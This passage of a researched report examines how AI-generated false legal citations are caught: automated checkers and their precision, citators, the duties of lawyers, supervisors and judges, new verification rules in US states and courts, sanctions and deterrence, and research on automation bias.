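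Mellea-LRC, an open-source checker, also checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the point it is cited for. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that the team ran it on 26 real filings with false citations, at about eight minutes each, but gives no accuracy figures.

Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, recommends reading the cited case carefully to catch a misstatement, and notes that the organisation's own lookup does not check whether a case supports the claim it is cited for.

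### Is the case still good law?

CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law, so Free Law Project is building a free citator. In early tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90% and an F1 above 80% (Free Law Project, 2025). Those scores mean that up to a third of its warnings could have been false. Newer models should do better, but Hicks reported in November 2026 that the citator was not ready. The team is testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to label. Until it is ready, a lawyer needs a commercial citator, whose flags have the limits already described.

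### Why most flags can be false

A benchmark needs many bad citations, but a real brief usually has few. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, two of them bad, and a checker wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Even if it catches both bad citations, it will also flag about five sound ones (98 × 0.05 = 4.9), so about five of its seven flags will be wrong.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

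br / (br + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of citations that are bad, r is the checker's recall and f is its false-alarm rate. With r = 1 and f = 5%, the result is 29% if 2% of the citations are bad and 87% if 25% are bad, as in LePhantomCite. The same checker would look three times as precise on the benchmark as on the brief.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for a language model. On court opinions, 11 of the 14 set-ups that Verma tested wrongly flagged more than 10% of the sound citations. LePhantomCite's results imply rates of about 40% for GPT-5 and 6% for Claude Code, if each flag concerned a different citation.

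At those rates, GPT-5 would flag about 39 sound citations in the 100-citation brief and, on average, 1.7 of the two bad ones. A lawyer using it would open about 41 cases instead of 100, and one bad citation would still get through in roughly every three such briefs. Claude Code would flag about six sound citations and 1.3 bad ones, so the lawyer would open only seven or eight cases, but about three bad citations would get through in every four briefs. These figures are illustrative, since an agent can flag one citation twice and real briefs have a different mix of errors.

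### Which checks answer which questions

| Question | Automated check | How well it does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the reference and compare the names | GPT-5 caught every fake in Liu and colleagues' test, but the lookup cannot find about one real citation in ten |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Search the text, allowing for ellipses and brackets | GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations, but wrong pages are much harder |
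| Did the court hold the point? | Have a model compare the claim with the judgment | GPT-5 caught 83% of misrepresentations; the best model in Demir and Canbaz's test accepted 3.5% of false notes; neither test separates holdings from dicta |
| Does it bind this court? | Apply a chart of which courts bind which | None of these benchmarks tests it |
| Is it still good law? | Consult a citator | Commercial citators miss some negative treatment, and the free one is not ready |
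| Does it govern these facts? | None | A lawyer has to judge, and competent lawyers may disagree |

Access to case law limits every check in the table. Without a complete collection, a checker cannot tell an invented case from a missing one. It needs the full text to find a quotation or judge a claim, and the printed page numbers to confirm a pincite. If the judgment that overruled a case is missing, the older case will look like good law. A lawyer comparing the facts also needs the whole judgment.

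US court opinions are in the public domain, but Liu and colleagues point out that no single free service has them all. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. These limits are hardest on people who represent themselves, since they are the least likely to have a subscription.

Canada has a free national database, CanLII, that is generally complete for cases decided since 2001. In 2025, an Ontario tribunal could therefore expect a person without a lawyer to use "a simple search on CanLII" to confirm that a case exists. But CanLII did not allow automated agents to search it when Liu and colleagues published their summary, so a free checking program could not use it.

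## Which human and institutional checks catch the errors?

Someone still has to open the cases that checking software flags and decide whether they support the brief. That could be the lawyer who drafts the document, a supervising or local lawyer, the opponent, the judge's law clerk, the judge or an appeal court. An invented case that the drafter catches never reaches a court, so the records mostly show what opponents and judges catch. Nobody can count the errors that lawyers remove before filing.

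### The drafter

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court, lawyer or not, certifies after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" that existing law supports the legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. In principle this certification covers all six questions, since existing law does not support an argument that rests on an overruled decision. But the rule requires only a reasonable inquiry, and a lawyer does not break it just by losing a debatable point about a precedent.

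The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of lawyers, applied its model ethics rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but before filing, the lawyer must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority. The ABA's narrower rule on candour requires a lawyer to disclose adverse controlling authority only if the lawyer knows of it. A lawyer whose search tool missed the binding case would therefore comply with the candour rule but not with the opinion.

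The English High Court set out lawyers' duties in June 2025, in a joint judgment on two cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' free database of judgments. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research, as the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* did with his client's. The court also expects managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers comply. If lawyers don't comply, the court's responses can range from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

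A drafter with a legal database is in the best position to check a citation. Looking up a case takes a minute or two, though reading it takes longer. Liu and colleagues list several lawyers who told judges they had not had time to check AI-generated citations.

### Supervisors and local lawyers

A supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues and assistants follow the ethics rules. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026), Opinion 512 extends this duty to AI tools by treating them like non-lawyer assistants. In practice, a supervisor often reads the draft but not the cases it cites, as Peter LoDuca did in *Mata*, and can miss invented citations because the draft still reads well.

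Some courts now make law firms pay for errors in their briefs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a Chicago case in which a brief misrepresented the law fourteen times. The judge ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500 towards the other side's fees.

Federal courts often require a lawyer from another state to work with a local one. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the judge found that the local lawyer had willfully failed to "meaningfully participate" and ordered that lawyer to pay 15% of the defendants' costs for the affected briefs, more than $14,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers in a Delaware case had broken the conduct rules, but the magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The judge spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief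 at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. If a late brief excuses the local lawyer, that lawyer is a weak check, because the out-of-state lawyer decides when the brief arrives.

### Opponents, clerks, judges and appeal courts

No rule requires opponents to check the other side's citations, but they have the most to gain from finding a fake one. In *Couvrette*, the defendants repeatedly pointed out the false citations and then asked for sanctions. But opponents can also miss an invented case, or even repeat it, as in the dispute over the dog Kyra.

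Law clerks, often recent graduates who do research for a judge, generally have access to commercial databases, so they can read the cited cases and consult a citator. This takes time. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit had to verify every citation in the briefs separately, and found more than two dozen that were wrong, misrepresented or nonexistent. Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider opponents, clerks and judges badly placed to do this work.

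A careful panel of judges can still catch many errors. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification into statute* describes *Guerra Quezada v. United States*, a Fifth Circuit decision from August 2026. The judges searched for a quotation attributed to a 1922 Supreme Court case and could not find it there or in any other opinion. They also noticed that the lawyers had credited a dissenting judge's words to the majority and cited a Seventh Circuit decision as a Fourth Circuit one. The judges did not mention AI. They treated some of the clients' claims as forfeited, partly because of the defective citations, but only warned the lawyer.

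An appeal court can correct a trial judge only if a party appeals, and it mostly considers the points the parties raise. It may still catch errors that the trial court missed. In *Boettcher v. Boettcher*, Arizona appeal judges struck out a quotation that appeared in neither of the two cases cited for it. The party that offered the quotation had already used it in the trial court.

Legal publishers also keep invented cases from spreading through real judgments. According to UNC Law Library, by 5 June 2026 LexisNexis had attached a warning to 889 decisions that discuss or cite cases suspected of being invented, and Westlaw had done so for 797. Both try not to link the invented citations to anything. Since Judge Castel's order, *Varghese* has appeared in only one other court's decision, which used it to illustrate the danger.

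### Disclosure rules and verification rules

ComplexDiscovery reports that more than 300 federal and state judges now require some form of disclosure about AI, and that no two of their rules are identical. The federal trial court for northern Texas, for example, requires lawyers who use generative AI on a brief to disclose it on the first page, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025).

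A judge or opponent can use disclosure to decide when to look harder, but not to answer any of the six questions, because a brief may be flawless or contain invented cases whether or not it discloses AI use. Lawyers may not know that they used AI, like the English prosecutor whose invented case came from an internet search. And if nearly every lawyer uses AI, a notice on every brief won't help the judge decide which ones to check more closely.

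In 2026, Florida replaced AI disclosure requirements with a verification rule, which applies to a citation wherever it came from. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), whoever signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule took effect on 15 June, and on the same date the court stopped Florida's lower courts from imposing their own patchwork of AI disclosure and certification requirements.

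The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have signers verify that "the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Demir, writing that month, still described it as a proposal. The accompanying comment excludes disputes over "the interpretation, application, or persuasive force of existing authorities". The rule therefore does not cover whether a case binds the court or governs the facts. It also does not cover overruled cases, since an overruled holding is not fabricated.

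Both states hold signers to a stricter standard on citations than on the merits. A signer vouches for the merits only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but neither rule applies that phrase to citations. An honest citation mistake could therefore breach either rule, although judges may decide not to sanction it.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the state's rule on candour. The comment would require lawyers to ensure, before submitting any authority, that it is not "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The second round of public comment closed on 6 August, and the state's Supreme Court would have to adopt any change.

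The other change is a statute, Senate Bill 574. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars court papers from containing a citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified". It also requires attorneys to disclose their use of generative AI for all documents they submit to a court.

The statute's wording follows a 2025 decision in which a California appeal court wrote that the responsible attorney must have "personally read and verified" every citation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows that legislators later deleted "read and". The deletion matters because a lawyer can confirm that a case exists without reading it, and would then miss a misstated holding. Farella had objected that the earlier version would be costly, since a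 lawyer who must verify citations personally cannot leave the work to junior staff.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, has announced the strictest federal appeals rule on AI hallucinations so far. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that from January, lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. If they violate the rule, the court can disregard the affected argument or dismiss the appeal.

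| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Signer's duty | Questions it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | In force | Reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports the argument | All six, loosely |
| Northern District of Texas | In force | Disclose AI use | None |
| Florida | In force | Vouch that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Existence, and probably quotation and holding |
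| Texas state courts | Proposed, with no final rule reported by October | Verify that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Existence, quotation and invented holdings |
| California candour comment | Proposed | Verify that no authority is fabricated, misstated or out of context | Existence, quotation and holding |
| California SB 574 | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Personally verify citations and disclose AI use | Existence, the rest unclear |
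| Tenth Circuit | In force from January 2027 | Certify human verification of authorities and quotations | Existence and quotation, perhaps holding |

The new rules add little to what Rule 11 and its state equivalents already required of a careful lawyer. They mainly make a breach easier to prove, because a judge no longer has to decide how much inquiry was reasonable. The other questions still depend on the opponent's arguments and the judge's own research.

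### People without a lawyer

Florida's rule, the Texas proposal, and the Tenth Circuit's rule all apply to self-represented litigants. So does a Connecticut rule, described in Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, that requires filers to verify AI-generated citations independently. SB 574's citation clause mentions only attorneys.

People without a lawyer can look up and read cases for free on CourtListener, but its collection has gaps and it has no citator yet. Many public law libraries let visitors use Westlaw or Lexis, but this helps only people who know about the problem and can travel there.

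Canada's free CanLII database, which the Federation of Law Societies of Canada maintains, also lists later decisions that cite a case, so a reader can start checking whether the case is still good law. That makes it fairer for a Canadian tribunal to blame a litigant for not checking. But free access does not ensure that people search, and Liu and colleagues do not compare error rates in the two countries.

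Liu and colleagues argue that sanctions and disclosure rules were not designed for self-represented litigants, whose share of the known cases rises every year. Raising penalties alone may lead these litigants to give up AI, although judges recognise that they could gain the most from it. Courts also have to consider the other side's costs. Nippon Life Insurance says it spent about $300,000 responding to 21 motions and other papers that a former claimant drafted with ChatGPT. It is suing OpenAI, which calls the complaint meritless. If Nippon wins, developers could have a reason to stop their chatbots from drafting such filings.

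### Judges who use AI

Judges also use AI tools. ComplexDiscovery describes a Northwestern University survey sent to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use, and 45.5% said their court's administration had not provided AI training. Because only 22% replied, the true share of users could be quite different, especially if judges interested in AI were more likely to reply.

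California has addressed judges' duty to verify AI output, although ComplexDiscovery concludes that no court has. The state's Rule 10.430 required every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025, and the policies must deal with false output. The rule covers court staff and the work that judges do outside deciding cases. When deciding cases, judges have only Standard 10.80, which is a recommendation. Legislators dropped a proposal from SB 574 that would have made judges disclose when AI had helped with a ruling. The statute instead directs the state's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, to revisit the standard.

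A party who suspects that a judge relied on AI has few remedies. In August 2026, a federal judge in Nevada dismissed a lawsuit alleging that a state judge had let AI decide a case. Judges are immune from such suits, so the federal judge did not need to determine whether the allegation was true. The party's remaining options were an appeal or a complaint to the body that disciplines judges.

### Do sanctions deter?

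Cases have risen despite the penalties. UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, more than twice the 2025 pace. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each because smaller fines had not stopped the problem. Both already had disciplinary records, and another court had suspended one of them for lying to it while he was working on these appeals.

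But AI use has risen too, and nobody knows how many filings involve it. If lawyers and litigants filed three times as many AI-assisted briefs and courts found errors in twice as many, the error rate would have fallen by a third.

The timing also limits what the increase can show. UIC Law Library mentions a 2025 Florida award of more than $85,000 in attorney fees, but several other large penalties, including the fines in *Whiting* and the fee award in *Couvrette*, date from March 2026 and could hardly have affected first-quarter filings. Damien Charlotin's quarterly counts fell after the first quarter, and Henderson reports that Charlotin credits greater awareness as well as better models. Publicity about sanctions may have raised awareness, but some of the fall reflects decisions Charlotin has not yet found.

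Whether a penalty makes checking worthwhile depends on the chance of getting caught. The Oregon Court of Appeals charges lawyers $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation. At GPT-5.1's error rate, a 20-citation brief contains about 1.3 bad citations, or $650 in penalties if the court finds them all. If courts caught one such brief in ten, the average penalty would be $65. Checking 20 citations at five minutes each would cost $500 for a lawyer who bills $300 an hour. ComplexDiscovery suggests that firms compare the cost of checking with the penalty if every citation were fake, which would be $10,000 for this brief and greatly overstates the risk.

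The fixed charge alone would therefore not persuade a lawyer who cared only about money to check citations, but larger consequences could. In *Couvrette*, the sanction and the other side's fees came to about $110,000, and the clients lost their claims. At GPT-5.1's rate, 74% of 20-citation briefs contain a bad citation. If a lawyer lost $100,000 for each such brief caught, checking would save money even if courts caught only about one in 150. These incentives do not affect people who do not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

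### Is a human reader enough?

The new rules assume that a human who checks will notice the error. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, gives some reason to doubt this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

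A lawyer who reads only the brief may be easier to mislead than the radiologists, who had the image in front of them, because the lawyer has not seen the court's decision. But the lawyer can settle whether a case exists by looking it up, whereas the radiologists had to make a difficult visual judgment. Automation bias is therefore likely to matter most when the case is real and the lawyer must decide whether it supports the claim, particularly if a model has supplied a convincing explanation.

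An experiment in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) came closer to legal work. It randomly assigned law students to complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made most tasks faster. Students using o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those using Vincent AI handed in about as much as those without AI. Although the students were responsible for what they submitted, the amount of invented material in their work depended partly on which tool they had.

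People also miss human errors, such as those a checking agent found in appeal briefs written before ChatGPT. Neither experiment measured how often a practising lawyer catches a misstated holding when told to look for one. Researchers could plant errors in briefs, as Liu and colleagues did for software, and give the briefs to lawyers working to an ordinary deadline.
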